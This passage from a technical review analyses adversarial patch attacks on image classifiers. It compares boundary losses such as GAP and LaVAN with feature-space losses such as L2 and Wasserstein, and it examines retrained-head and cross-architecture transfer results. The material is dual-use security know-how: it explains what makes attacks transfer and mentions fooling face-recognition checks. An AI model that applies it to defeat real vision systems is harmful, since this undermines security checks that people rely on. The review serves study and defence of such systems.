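That choice matters more for a patch. In the Activation Attack, each source image gets its own perturbation and its own target. A universal patch has to work in thousands of scenes, and the rest of each scene goes on contributing to the features. Labarbarie and colleagues adapted the method to patches under the name L2. Here δ is the patch and e its location, because l now stands for a layer. With y = fₗ(xₜ) as the target point, the L2 patch minimises

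(1/n) Σᵢ ‖fₗ(A(δ, xᵢ, t, e)) − y‖²

over n training images. The square is new, since the Activation Attack used the plain distance. For a single image, squaring doesn't change which result is best. Over many images it does, because a few large misses then count for more than many small ones.

Labarbarie and colleagues doubt that one patch can move many different scenes to the same point in feature space, and they found that the results depended heavily on which picture the point came from. They add that one network may classify a picture correctly while another gets it wrong. An attack that imitates that picture perfectly would then fail on the second network.

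### Learning what a class looks like

An attacker can avoid choosing a single picture by learning what the features of the whole class look like. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, kept the source network fixed and trained a small auxiliary network gₗ,c for each layer l and class c of interest. It received the features fₗ(x) and estimated the probability that the image belonged to class c and not to any other class. Their Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) looks for the perturbation δ that maximises this probability for the target class:

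gₗ,c(fₗ(x + δ))

One variant also reduces the probability of the original class, as LaVAN does at the output. Another adds a disruption term:

gₗ,c(fₗ(x + δ)) + η ‖fₗ(x + δ) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

The variant with disruption had the highest targeted transfer, even though Inkawhich and colleagues set η to only one millionth. This is plausibly because attacks of this type usually step by the sign of the gradient and ignore its size. Once the auxiliary network gives the target class a probability near 1, the gradient of the first term nearly vanishes, and even a tiny second term can determine whether pixel values rise or fall.

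FDA is closer to a boundary attack than its name suggests. Each auxiliary network is a classifier with a decision boundary between class c and everything else, and the attack pushes the features across that boundary. The attacker trains this classifier at a middle layer, and Inkawhich and colleagues stress that its boundary doesn't coincide with the one in the source model's head. The loss does not penalise features for going well beyond any real example of class c, as long as the auxiliary network still assigns them to that class.

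In a follow-up, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, tested whether the source model's class scores could still add anything. They made perturbations on ResNet-50 and measured the targeted success rate on DenseNet-121:

| Loss | Targeted success on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|
| Class scores only (a standard attack with momentum) | 3.0% |
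| FDA with disruption, one hidden layer | 19.4% |
| FDA with disruption, five hidden layers | 38.6% |
| FDA with disruption, one hidden layer, plus class scores | 40.3% |
| FDA with disruption, five hidden layers, plus class scores | 57.9% |

The proposed explanation is that the auxiliary network's estimate at the best layer for transfer correlates only weakly with the source model's final output, so FDA alone did not reliably produce the target class even on the source model. Attacks using class scores alone transferred very badly, but adding class scores to an attack that also had to satisfy a condition on the hidden features doubled its success rate. This suggests that using class scores does not always tie an attack to its source model.

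### The Wasserstein patch

Labarbarie and colleagues compare two sets of feature vectors directly, without training a classifier to separate them. One set comes from images that contain the patch, and the other from real images of the target class. They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving one distribution onto another. For two distributions μ and ν it is

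W_p^p(μ, ν) = inf over π of ∫ ‖x − y‖^p dπ(x, y)

Each π is a transport plan, which specifies how much of the mass at every point x of μ goes to every point y of ν. The infimum, written inf, is the smallest value over all plans. If both sets have the same number of points, the best plan can pair them one to one. The power p determines how heavily longer distances count. Labarbarie and colleagues use p = 2, although p = 1 worked about equally well.

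Suppose that features are single numbers on a line. Two attacked images have features at 0 and 1, and two images of the target class have features at 4 and 6. Pairing 0 with 4 and 1 with 6 costs (16 + 25)/2 = 20.5. The other pairing costs (36 + 9)/2 = 22.5, so the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is 20.5. Now suppose that the patch shifts both attacked points to the right by s. The cost becomes

((4 − s)² + (5 − s)²) / 2

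which is smallest at s = 4.5. The attacked points then land at 4.5 and 5.5, inside the target cluster. An attacker who matched only the point at 4 would minimise ((4 − s)² + (3 − s)²)/2 instead. The best shift would be 3.5, which puts the points at 3.5 and 4.5, on the edge of the cluster. Overshooting is costly too. A shift of 10 raises the squared Wasserstein distance to 30.5, which is worse than not moving at all.

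In this example, the Wasserstein distance does better than a badly chosen target point, but not better than a well-chosen one. The mean of the target cluster is 5, and aiming at 5 would also give a shift of 4.5. When every point moves by the same amount, only the means matter. The Wasserstein loss has an advantage over the class mean only if the patch can move different images by different amounts, which a nonlinear encoder makes possible. The patch could then move 0 to 4 and 1 to 6, reducing the Wasserstein loss to zero, whereas minimizing a point loss would move both to the same point. Labarbarie and colleagues aimed their L2 patches at single images, so their comparison can't show how much of the improvement an attacker could get just by aiming at the class mean.

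Labarbarie and colleagues also explain why they did not use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of the difference between distributions:

KL(μ ‖ ν) = Σ μ(x) log( μ(x) / ν(x) )

In the example, half of μ lies at 0, where ν has no mass, so the ratio and the divergence are both infinite. Shifting both points together by any amount leaves the divergence infinite, because two points one unit apart can't both land on two points that are two units apart. Gradient descent therefore has no gradient to follow, whereas the Wasserstein distance falls steadily as the points get closer.

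Computing the best plan becomes slow for large sets, since the worst-case time grows a little faster than the cube of the number of points. On a line it is easy, because the best plan pairs the points in order of size. In terms of the quantile functions Q, where Q(s) is the value below which a share s of the distribution lies,

W_p^p(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ |Q_μ(s) − Q_ν(s)|^p ds

The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this shortcut in many dimensions. It projects every feature vector onto a random direction θ, computes the distance between the two sets of projections, and averages the result over directions:

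SW_p^p(μ, ν) = average over θ of W_p^p(θ·μ, θ·ν)

where θ·μ is the distribution of the projections of μ. Labarbarie and colleagues used 500 random directions, and larger numbers gave no clear benefit. Slicing saved them very little time. They trained on only 50 images at once, and a patch took about 20 minutes with the exact distance and 19 with the sliced one.

The full objective for the patch is

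δ* = arg min over δ of E[ Σₗ OT(μₗ, νₗ) + TV(δ) ]

OT is either the exact or the sliced distance, raised to the power p. μₗ is the distribution of the features at layer l for images that contain the patch, and νₗ is the corresponding distribution for real images of the target class. TV is the total variation of the patch. Each step of training works as follows:

1. Paste the patch into a batch of images at random locations and with random transformations.
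2. Run the encoder, and average each layer's output over positions to get one feature vector per image. (The left-right objection of Gao and colleagues therefore doesn't apply here.)
3. Find the best plan between these vectors and those of the target class, or, for the sliced distance, the best plan along each random direction.
4. Follow the gradient of the cost back to the patch. It pulls each attacked vector towards the target vectors that the plan has assigned to it.

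Labarbarie and colleagues normally used only the last layer of the encoder. Their loss doesn't use the head, so the attack doesn't depend on the head's particular weights. It still depends on the encoder having been trained for classification, because that training shaped the last layer's features so that a linear head could separate the classes.

The attacker also needs pictures of the target class, which GAP and LaVAN do not require. Labarbarie and colleagues varied the number of target points from 1 to 900 and found that the attack was more successful with more points.

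L2 is the special case with a single target point. If ν consists of one point y, every plan has to send all the mass there, so there is nothing left to optimise in the choice of plan. Writing xᵢ for the feature vectors of the n attacked images,

W₂²(μ, ν) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖²

This is exactly the L2 loss. With p = 1, the same argument gives the original Activation Attack's loss, the average unsquared distance. Since Labarbarie and colleagues trained both patches the same way, a difference in transfer between the L2 patch and the exact Wasserstein patch should come mainly from the number and choice of target points.

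### TTP and M3D

Two other methods in the 2024 comparison are harder to classify. TTP, short for "transferable targeted perturbations", comes from Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. They attributed poor targeted transfer to losses that use class-boundary information, which varies from one model to another, and proposed to match distributions instead. A generator alters the source images. The source network D, with its weights fixed, then turns an altered image x′ and a real image xₜ of the target class into vectors, and the softmax σ turns these into probabilities. Training minimises

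KL(σ(D(x′)) ‖ σ(D(xₜ))) + KL(σ(D(xₜ)) ‖ σ(D(x′)))

averaged over pairs of images. Further terms repeat the comparison for randomly rotated, cropped and recoloured copies, and match the pattern of similarities between images in a batch.

Whether TTP is a feature-space attack depends on D. If the source network learned without labels, D(x) is a vector of features. If it learned the ImageNet classes, D(x) has 1,000 entries, one per class, and the loss compares class probabilities. TTP is then a boundary attack as defined here, although Naseer and colleagues describe it as working in feature space without boundary information. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes TTP as matching label distributions. Labarbarie and colleagues list TTP separately from the boundary methods in their main experiments but include it among them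 in an appendix.

TTP differs from GAP in what it requires of the class scores. GAP's loss depends only on the probability of the target class. A classifier shown a photograph of a brown bear may also give some probability to other kinds of bear, and TTP is designed to reproduce all of these probabilities. The KL divergence stays finite here, unlike in the example on the line, because the softmax gives every class a probability above zero. But TTP pairs altered and real images arbitrarily instead of searching for the best pairing, so its main term draws every altered image towards something like the average output for the class.

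M3D stands for "minimizing maximum model discrepancy". Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start from a bound on the attack's error, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the attacker's chosen class:

error on the target model ≤ error on the source model + largest disagreement between any two accurate classifiers + a small remainder

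If an attack works on the source model and the target model classifies the altered images the same way, the attack also works on the target model. The attacker can't measure that agreement, so Zhao and colleagues bound the attack's failure on the target model using the worst case among all classifiers that do the task well. An ordinary targeted attack reduces only the first term of this bound, which measures the attack's failure on the source model.

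To reduce the second, M3D trains two classifiers, D₁ and D₂, in alternation with a generator. The classifiers learn to label clean images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible about the altered ones. The generator learns to make both predict the target class and to reduce their disagreement:

- Generator: minimise L_CE(D₁, target) + L_CE(D₂, target) + |D₁ − D₂|
- Classifiers: maximise |D₁ − D₂| − (cross-entropy of both on clean images)

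All of these quantities come from the classifiers' outputs, so M3D is a boundary attack on two boundaries that keep changing. It tries to prevent overfitting directly, without using hidden features. Its weakness is that two networks have to represent every accurate classifier. Both start from pretrained weights, and training may never make them resemble a network of a very different design.

The methods differ in how much they depend on class scores and on pictures of the target class:

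| Method | Pictures of the target class | Source model's class scores in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nakka and Salzmann | None | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | Yes, alongside feature distances |
| Intermediate Level Attack | None | No, but usually in the attack that supplies the direction |
| Activation Attack and L2 | One, as the point to match | Only if the attacker chooses the output layer |
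| Statistic alignment | One, as the image to match | No |
| Feature Distribution Attack | Many, to train the auxiliary networks | Only in the version with cross-entropy |
| Wasserstein patch | Many | No |
| TTP | Many | Yes, if the source model learned from labels |
| M3D | None specifically | Yes, from two changing models |

TTP and M3D originally trained a generator to make a different faint perturbation for each image. Labarbarie and colleagues replaced the generator with direct optimisation of a single patch, so their experiments test the two losses, not the complete methods. The M3D patch took 66 minutes to train and was unstable. Labarbarie and colleagues suggest that a patch shifts the features much further than a faint perturbation does, and that M3D was not designed for such large shifts.

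## Why would crossing one model's boundary tie an attack to its weights?

A short calculation shows where the head's weights enter a boundary attack such as GAP, and why they don't enter feature-distance losses such as those used by L2 and the Wasserstein patch.

### The gradient at the features

Write h for the feature vector f(x). GAP raises the log-probability of the target class, which is

log Pr(target | x) = w_target · h + b_target − log Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

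To find out which way this pushes the features, differentiate with respect to h. The first term gives w_target. The logarithm gives an average of all the head's weight vectors, each weighted by the probability of its class. The gradient is therefore

w_target − Σₖ Pr(k | x) wₖ

or, because the probabilities sum to one,

Σₖ Pr(k | x) (w_target − wₖ)

Each vector w_target − wₖ is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the target class and class k. The attack therefore pushes the features directly toward the boundaries between the target and the other classes to which the model currently gives the highest probabilities. Suppose a clean image gets 90% for "banana", 9% for "lemon" and almost nothing for the target. The gradient is close to 0.90 (w_target − w_banana) + 0.09 (w_target − w_lemon). The directions are differences between rows of the source model's W, and the probabilities that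 weight them come from the same head.

The gradient of LaVAN's objective is w_target − w_original, and TnT's is the same when λ = 1. The main loss in the Casper et al. method has the same gradient as GAP's, apart from the sign.

The L2 loss for one image is ‖h − y‖², where y is the target point. Its gradient is 2(h − y), so each descent step moves the features straight towards y. For the exact Wasserstein distance, once the plan pairs each of n attacked vectors hᵢ with a target vector yᵢ, the gradient for hᵢ is 2(hᵢ − yᵢ)/n, and neither gradient contains a row of W.

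Both kinds of attack must turn a desired change in the features into a change in the pixels. If g is the gradient with respect to the features and J is the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel of the patch, then the gradient with respect to the pixels is Jᵀg. The Jacobian depends on the encoder's weights, so a feature-space attack can overfit the source encoder just as a boundary attack can. This calculation does not show that either attack will transfer to a network with a different encoder.

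A distance loss pulls the features back if they go past the target point, but GAP's and LaVAN's losses keep pushing them toward the target class. GAP's gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches one, while LaVAN's does not. A boundary attack can therefore push the features into regions where no real photograph lies, as long as the head assigns those regions to the target class.

Such regions are large, and Rezaei and Liu (2019) exploited them in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*. They attacked VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network whose encoder outputs 4,096 numbers. A real face raises many of these numbers at once, but Rezaei and Liu made images that push one number very high and keep the rest at or below zero. A linear head then chooses the class with the largest weight on that number, with high confidence. They report that a few attempts were enough to trigger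 some class in a head they had not seen, which would pass a face check that accepts any enrolled person. But the class depends on the new head's weights, so an attacker who wants a particular person can't tell from the encoder alone which image to use.

### Two heads on one encoder

Two equally good heads can classify an attacked image differently. Suppose an encoder outputs only two features, with images of the original class around (−2, 0) and images of the target class around (2, 0). A head scores an image by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results, and a positive score means "target". Head A has weights (1, 2) and head B has weights (1, −1). Both score the original class around −2 and the target class around 2, so testing them on typical images would not tell them apart.

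An attacker now optimises on head A and can shift the features by 2.5. The gradient of A's score is A's weight vector, (1, 2), so the boundary attack moves in that direction. A feature-space attack moves the same distance towards the target class.

| Features after the shift | Score on head A | Score on head B | Distance to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift: (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Along A's weights: (−0.88, 2.24) | 3.59 | −3.12 | 3.65 |
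| Towards the target class: (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the score is the difference between two logits, the boundary attack gives the target class a probability of 97% on head A but lowers it on head B from 12% to 4%. It also barely moves the features closer to the target class. The direct shift gives a probability of 62% on both heads, which is much lower than the boundary attack achieves on A but enough to change both predictions.

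The boundary attack crosses A's boundary after a distance of 0.89, whereas the direct route takes 2. A patch can move the features only a limited distance, so an optimiser that uses only A's scores will take the shorter route.

The direct shift works for a general reason. Let s and t be the centres of the original and target classes. Any head that classifies both centres correctly has w · t + b > 0 and w · s + b < 0, and subtracting one from the other gives

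w · (t − s) > 0

Moving from s towards t therefore raises the score on every such head, and the features always cross the boundary before they reach t. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) call a shift along the difference between class means "model-agnostic". They apply it to the input itself, where it works against linear models by design. They also derive conditions on the data under which it fools a linear head on a more complicated feature map.

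The example exaggerates the problem, because the weights of A and B point more than 90 degrees apart. A head with weights (1, 1) also classifies both centres correctly, and it would give the boundary attack a score of 1.35, so the attack would transfer. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends on how tightly training determines the weights. Here all the data lie on a horizontal line, so accuracy doesn't constrain the second weight. But training normally includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which would shrink the unneeded second weight and draw all three heads towards (1, 0). Real features vary in every direction, but only slightly in some, and the weights in those directions may depend a good deal on the starting values and the length of training. It would take an experiment to measure how much two real heads differ.

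### The retrained-head experiment

Labarbarie and colleagues ran one in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They took patches that they had optimised on Swin-T, kept its encoder, and trained a new linear head from scratch on the ImageNet training set. The new head was as accurate on clean images as the old one. They then tested the same patches again:

| Patch | Change in targeted success with the new head |
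|---|---|
| GAP | −61.4% |
| TTP | −51.8% |
| LaVAN | −42.6% |
| Wasserstein, exact | −5.6% |
| Wasserstein, sliced | −0.27% |

The figures seem more likely to be relative changes than percentage points, because Labarbarie and colleagues write that the success of the boundary patches fell "nearly by half", and the three boundary figures average 52%.

On that reading, a GAP patch that had worked on 80% of images would work on about 31% with the new head. Two heads trained on the same features and labels could easily have ended up almost identical, and then GAP would have lost very little. The loss is good evidence that a boundary patch can depend heavily on details of the head that don't affect the head's accuracy. TTP is designed to match all the class probabilities, but this did not protect it from a new head.

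The boundary patches also kept between about two fifths and three fifths of their success with a new head, so their success depended only partly on fitting the old one. When Labarbarie and colleagues moved patches between different Swin encoders, these three methods reached the target class less than 10% of the time. Unless the patches were already weak on Swin-T, changing the encoder must remove much of the success that remains after changing only the head.

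The small losses of the Wasserstein patches are less informative than they look. The new head had learned to recognise real images of the target class from the same features that the Wasserstein patch tries to imitate. If the patch moves an image's features among those of real bird houses, any accurate head on that encoder will classify it as a bird house. Changing the head therefore has almost no effect on a patch whose training objective leaves out the head. The result does confirm that the optimisation worked, since a patch that moved the features only just past the old boundary could have failed with the new head.

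The experiment has other limits. It left out TnT and the Casper et al. method, so it covers only two of the four patches that Labarbarie and colleagues single out as overfitting. It also left out the L2 patch. They don't report success rates before and after the change, which makes it hard to judge how much a given percentage matters. They tried only one encoder with one new head, and don't say how far the new head's weights were from the old head's.

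Most importantly, the encoder never changed, whereas an attacker who moves a patch to another network nearly always faces a new encoder as well as a new head. The experiment therefore shows that boundary patches overfit the head, but not that this is why they fail on other networks. Training a GAP patch against many heads on the same encoder could test that explanation. Such a patch should transfer to other networks far better than an ordinary one if the head is the main obstacle, but only slightly better if the encoder is.

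### Public encoders with private heads

Training an encoder is expensive, so many people download a public one and train only a small head for their own task (the "downstream" task). An attacker can download the same encoder but usually can't see the head. Attacking in this setting is a harder version of the retrained-head experiment, because the new head may have different classes and training images.

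Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the nearest parallel with patches in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*. They used six ResNet-18 encoders trained on ImageNet by self-supervision, which mostly does without labels. To run Brown and colleagues' patch (GAP), they had to attach an ImageNet head to each encoder and optimise against that. Their own patch needed no head, because they trained its generator to separate the features of attacked images from those of clean ones. They tested both patches on new heads for STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. GAP succeeded 35% to 79% of the time, depending on the encoder, and the feature-based patch 82% to 91%.

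This fits the explanation, but the feature-based patch also had the benefit of the generator and of a loss term that alters fine texture, either of which may account for some of the gap. The attacks were also untargeted.

The faint universal perturbations in the same comparison fit this pattern less well. UAP, a well-known 2017 method that adds up small pushes across the source model's decision boundary, succeeded 46% of the time on average. Three versions of PAP, a 2022 method that instead raises the activations of hidden layers, averaged 32% to 42%. So a boundary attack did better than a feature-space attack on heads that neither was fitted to. Leaving the head out of the loss evidently doesn't ensure good transfer if the loss moves the features in an unhelpful direction.

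Zhou and colleagues give a geometric account much like the two-head example. When a user fine-tunes a model, its boundaries move, and an attacked image that had only just left its class may fall back inside it. They therefore try to push the features as far from the original class as they can. They support this account only with two-dimensional maps of the features, which illustrate the idea but do not measure it.

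Heads for different tasks can differ even more. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses DINOv2, a public vision transformer, with one linear head for classification and another for segmentation, the task of outlining and labelling each object in an image. Attacks on one head's loss were the most effective against that head and less effective against the other. In three of the six examples shown, an attack on the segmentation head did not change the predicted class. Attacks on the classification head left the outlines almost untouched but changed the segmentation head's label for the object in four of the six. An attack that used neither head's loss damaged both tasks.

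An attack on the features can hurt some heads more than others. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that disturbing the attention inside the encoder does more harm to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, while disturbing its output features does more harm to classification and retrieval. A head uses only part of what the encoder computes, so an attacker who knows nothing about the head has to guess which part to disturb, and that guess affects how much harm the attack does.

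### Choosing the class on an unseen head

All of these downstream attacks aim to cause an error of any kind, but the patches in the 2024 comparison have to produce a chosen class. An attacker who doesn't know the head's classes can't choose one as a target. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose a target picture instead. They train a generator to add faint noise to each image so that its features match the picture's, and they count a success when the unseen head gives the noisy image and the picture the same label.

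It is easy to see why this should work. Suppose that the features of the attacked image are within a distance η of those of the chosen picture. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap between a head's scores for classes j and k can then differ between the two images by at most

‖wⱼ − wₖ‖ η

If the head classifies the chosen picture by a wider margin than this, it must give the attacked image the same label. The attacker needs a small η but doesn't need to know anything about the head.

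Lei and colleagues tested ten ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10. With a generator also trained on CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on average against heads for STL10, but only 61% against heads for ANIMALS10, a set of animal photographs. The ANIMALS10 rate ranged from 21% to 98% across encoders. When Lei and colleagues trained the generator on ANIMALS10 images instead, the average against the same kind of head rose to 98%. The lower rate was therefore mainly due to the generator overfitting its training images, rather than to the unfamiliar head.

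They also tried replacing the generator with a single noise pattern for all images. Success fell from nearly 100% to 76% on STL10, 35% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on ANIMALS10, which is no better than chance with ten classes. A patch is also a single pattern, so this gives some support to Labarbarie and colleagues' doubts about the L2 patch. But a visible patch can change its pixels much more than faint noise can, so the difficulty may be smaller for patches.

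### When the encoder changes a little

Users often continue training the encoder as well as the head, which is called fine-tuning. This case falls between a new head on the same encoder and an entirely different network. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied it with vision transformers and ten downstream datasets. For each image, the paper's method (DTA) searches for the layers that are easiest to disturb and makes their features as dissimilar as possible to those of the clean image. The paper compared DTA with NRDM, which disrupts one fixed layer, and with PAP. It also compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the encoder's weights, with LoRA and AdaptFormer, which freeze the original weights and train small additions.

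| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| NRDM | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| PAP | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |

The figures are the share of attacked images that the fine-tuned model misclassified, averaged over datasets and three ways of training the original encoder. All three attacks work on hidden features, and they did worst when the user had retrained the whole encoder. We would expect this from the Jacobian, since a loss that omits the head still depends on the encoder's weights. The effect was small for DTA and considerable for PAP. Zheng and colleagues did not include a boundary attack, so we can't tell from their results whether retraining would have weakened it more.

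*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) proposes that attacks made through the original head can transfer because each logit of a fine-tuned model may be a weighted sum of the pre-trained model's logits. A perturbation made on the pre-trained model would then probably mislead the fine-tuned one too. Such sums can exist when the encoder is frozen. If the old head has many classes, its rows may span the whole feature space, which makes any new row a combination of them. But the combination can include negative weights, and it can draw on hundreds of old logits, of which a boundary attack controls only one or two. Raising the old score for "banana" might therefore raise or lower a given new score. The argument is reasonable for an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the outputs change at all, but much weaker for a targeted one.

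### How the explanation developed

Early work on transfer focused more on why attacks succeed on other models than on why they fail. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues measured decision boundaries in simple models for handwritten digits and malware. In most cases, the distance from an input to the boundary was larger than the distance between two models' boundaries in the same direction. For a pair of neural networks, these distances averaged 1.64 and 0.32 in the direction of an attack. An attack that went slightly past one network's boundary would therefore usually fool the other.

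Boundary attacks would transfer well if that held for every network and every attack, but the same paper contains signs that it doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many perpendicular directions would each take a digit across the boundary. For two fully connected networks, they found about 44 directions on the source model, of which about 25 also worked on the target. For two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only 2 also worked on the target, so most of the ways to fool the convolutional source were specific to it. They also constructed a version of the digits task on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

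Xie and colleagues in 2018 and Lin and colleagues in 2019 discussed overfitting in terms of how the attacker optimises, and their accounts don't depend on where the attacker computes the loss. The idea that this location matters came from work on feature-space attacks, particularly by Inkawhich and colleagues in 2019 and Naseer and colleagues in 2021. Labarbarie and colleagues combined the two ideas for patches and added the retrained head as a test.

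Since then, other researchers have tended to assume that attacks overfit. Zheng and colleagues treat strong attacks' overfitting to their source model as a known problem, and extend the idea to fine-tuned copies of that model. Lei and colleagues say their generator transfers between encoders because it learns to disrupt features the encoders share and does not overfit one model. But all the encoders in that test were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and success on encoders other than the source ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%.

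## Which attacks transfer across architecture families?

In the main experiment of their 2024 paper, Labarbarie and colleagues changed the encoder as well as the head. An earlier result gave them reason to doubt that a feature-space loss alone would be enough. *Carpet-bombing patch* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) describes a patch that pushes the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 away from their clean values. The patch cut that network's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.7%, but cut a ResNet-18's only from 70.1% to 63.0%. That patch only had to cause errors, whereas the 2024 patches had to make other networks predict a chosen class.

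### One source network at a time

Labarbarie and colleagues used ten source networks: ResNet-34, three versions of ResNet-50 (with the original training, newer training and self-supervision), EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-Small, DeiT-Small and the three Swins. They picked nine target classes at random: salamander, starfish, bird house, bullfrog, pinwheel, mongoose, brown bear, accordion and common iguana. Each method produced one patch per class and source network, for a total of 90 patches per method. They optimised each patch for 100,000 steps on batches of 50 images, tried three learning rates, and kept the patch with the lowest loss on the source model, without using the target models to choose.

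The patches were 70 to 90 pixels wide at test time, covering about 10% to 16% of a standard 224 × 224 image. They sat at the side of the image, partly because central patches would have exaggerated the weakness of the older convolutional networks, which give more weight to the centre. In a separate test with 40-pixel patches, moving the patch from a corner to the centre lowered those networks' accuracy from 71.1% to 61.5%, but Swin's only from 81.4% to 80.7%.

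When the source and target belonged to the same family, the test used only the family's other members. For example, a patch made on Swin-Tiny was tested on Swin-Small and Swin-Base. All the figures below are therefore transfer rates. They are averages over the nine classes and the patch sizes, with each target family weighted equally, whether it contains nine networks or two.

The designs date from 2014 (VGG) to 2022 (ConvNeXt), two years before the paper appeared, so the results may not hold for newer vision models.

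This table shows the mean targeted success rate (%) across the six ordinary target families. Each column shows results for patches made on one family.

| Patch | Older convolutional | ResNets with newer training | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 10.22 | 6.26 | 15.46 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 2.12 |
| LaVAN | 8.67 | 4.98 | 5.30 | 0.52 | 2.24 | 2.58 |
| TnT | 2.11 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
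| Casper et al. | 2.75 | 3.17 | 3.81 | 0.29 | 3.09 | 0.67 |
| TTP | 9.43 | 6.99 | 13.77 | 2.53 | 4.64 | 1.83 |
| M3D | 5.19 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 0.52 | 2.74 | 1.69 |
| L2 (feature point) | 4.37 | 1.74 | 6.25 | 7.60 | 13.60 | 9.30 |
| Wasserstein, exact | 11.90 | 7.77 | 15.24 | 9.82 | 16.32 | 21.14 |
| Wasserstein, sliced | 7.60 | 7.17 | 10.13 | 10.76 | 15.01 | 22.56 |

Labarbarie and colleagues report only the best result for a patch version of the logit loss, a mean of 7.55%, and don't name the source family.

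### Swin, ConvNeXt and DeiT as sources

The Swin column gives the strongest support for the overfitting explanation. The exact Wasserstein patch does about ten times as well as GAP, and even the L2 patch, which aims at the features of a single picture, does more than four times as well. GAP patches made on Swin rarely worked on other families, reaching the target class on 1.46% of images for the older convolutional networks, 0.66% for EfficientNet and 1.58% for DeiT. Pasting in a picture of a real object of the target class, with no optimisation, worked about as well or better, at 2.85%, 0.86% and 1.57% on the same three families.

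GAP patches also transferred poorly within the Swin family. A patch made on one Swin network worked on the other two 6.15% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the exact Wasserstein patch. The three Swins have the same basic design and differ mainly in size, so a difference in architecture can't explain GAP's failure. Labarbarie and colleagues saw this pattern on Swin and ConvNeXt and interpreted it as overfitting in all the earlier methods.

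The table below separates success inside the source model's family from success outside it. The "other five" columns are averages calculated from the paper's figures, in per cent.

| Source family | GAP, same family | GAP, other five | Exact Wasserstein, same family | Exact Wasserstein, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional | 36.6 | 4.9 | 39.7 | 6.4 |
| ResNets with newer training | 9.6 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
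| EfficientNet | 29.9 | 12.6 | 32.0 | 11.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.0 | 0.5 | 25.1 | 6.8 |
| DeiT | 11.5 | 1.7 | 39.5 | 11.7 |
| Swin | 6.2 | 1.3 | 49.1 | 15.6 |

Exact Wasserstein patches made on Swin were eight times as successful as GAP on the other Swins and about twelve times as successful on the other five families. Most of the advantage therefore appears even on closely related networks, as we would expect if GAP had fitted the weights of one network and not just the general design of its family.

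The comparison doesn't give white-box success rates, meaning success on the source models, so a low score on Swin-Small could also come from a patch that never worked properly on Swin-Tiny. The retrained-head test makes this less likely for GAP, LaVAN and TTP on Swin-Tiny. Those patches lost much of their success when only the head changed, so they must have worked to some extent with the original head.

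No such test exists for ConvNeXt, where the problem is more serious. GAP patches made on ConvNeXt-Small reached the target class only 0.97% of the time on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a smaller network of the same design. LaVAN, TnT and the Casper et al. method all stayed below 0.5%, while the photograph of a real object succeeded 0.54% of the time. These patches may have overfitted to ConvNeXt-Small, or the optimisation may have failed even on that model. Patches made with the exact Wasserstein loss worked 25.1% of the time on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so a good patch was possible.

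The DeiT results support the overfitting explanation less strongly. GAP had some success on the other DeiTs but lost about 85% of it on average outside the family. The exact Wasserstein patch had much more success on the other DeiTs and lost about 70% of it. With this source model, L2 did nearly as well as the Wasserstein patches, with a mean of 13.6%, so most of the improvement over GAP came from matching features, and matching a whole distribution added little.

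L2 reached 20.2% within the ConvNeXt family and 23.2% within the Swin family, so it is an exception to the statement that all the earlier methods failed on these architectures. It was not far behind the exact Wasserstein patch on ConvNeXt but well short of it on Swin. The remark about overfitting therefore applies better to the boundary patches than to L2.

The four boundary patches central to the claim also differ. The Casper et al. method shows the clearest loss of success outside the source family. Its patches made on EfficientNet-B0 worked 14.9% of the time on other EfficientNets but 1.6% on average elsewhere, and those made on DeiT-Small fell from 10.2% to 1.7%. TnT's flower patches never exceeded 6% for any combination of the six ordinary families. Such widespread failure is weak evidence of overfitting unless the flowers are also shown to work on their source model. Doan and colleagues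 showed high white-box success for their original flowers, but on other networks and with a different training procedure.

### EfficientNet and the older networks

With EfficientNet-B0 as the source, GAP and the exact Wasserstein patch are practically tied, at 15.46% and 15.24%. The tie isn't an accident of averaging, because the two methods also have similar results on each target family:

| Target family | GAP from EfficientNet | Exact Wasserstein from EfficientNet |
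|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional | 37.33% | 35.12% |
| ResNets with newer training | 10.11% | 10.45% |
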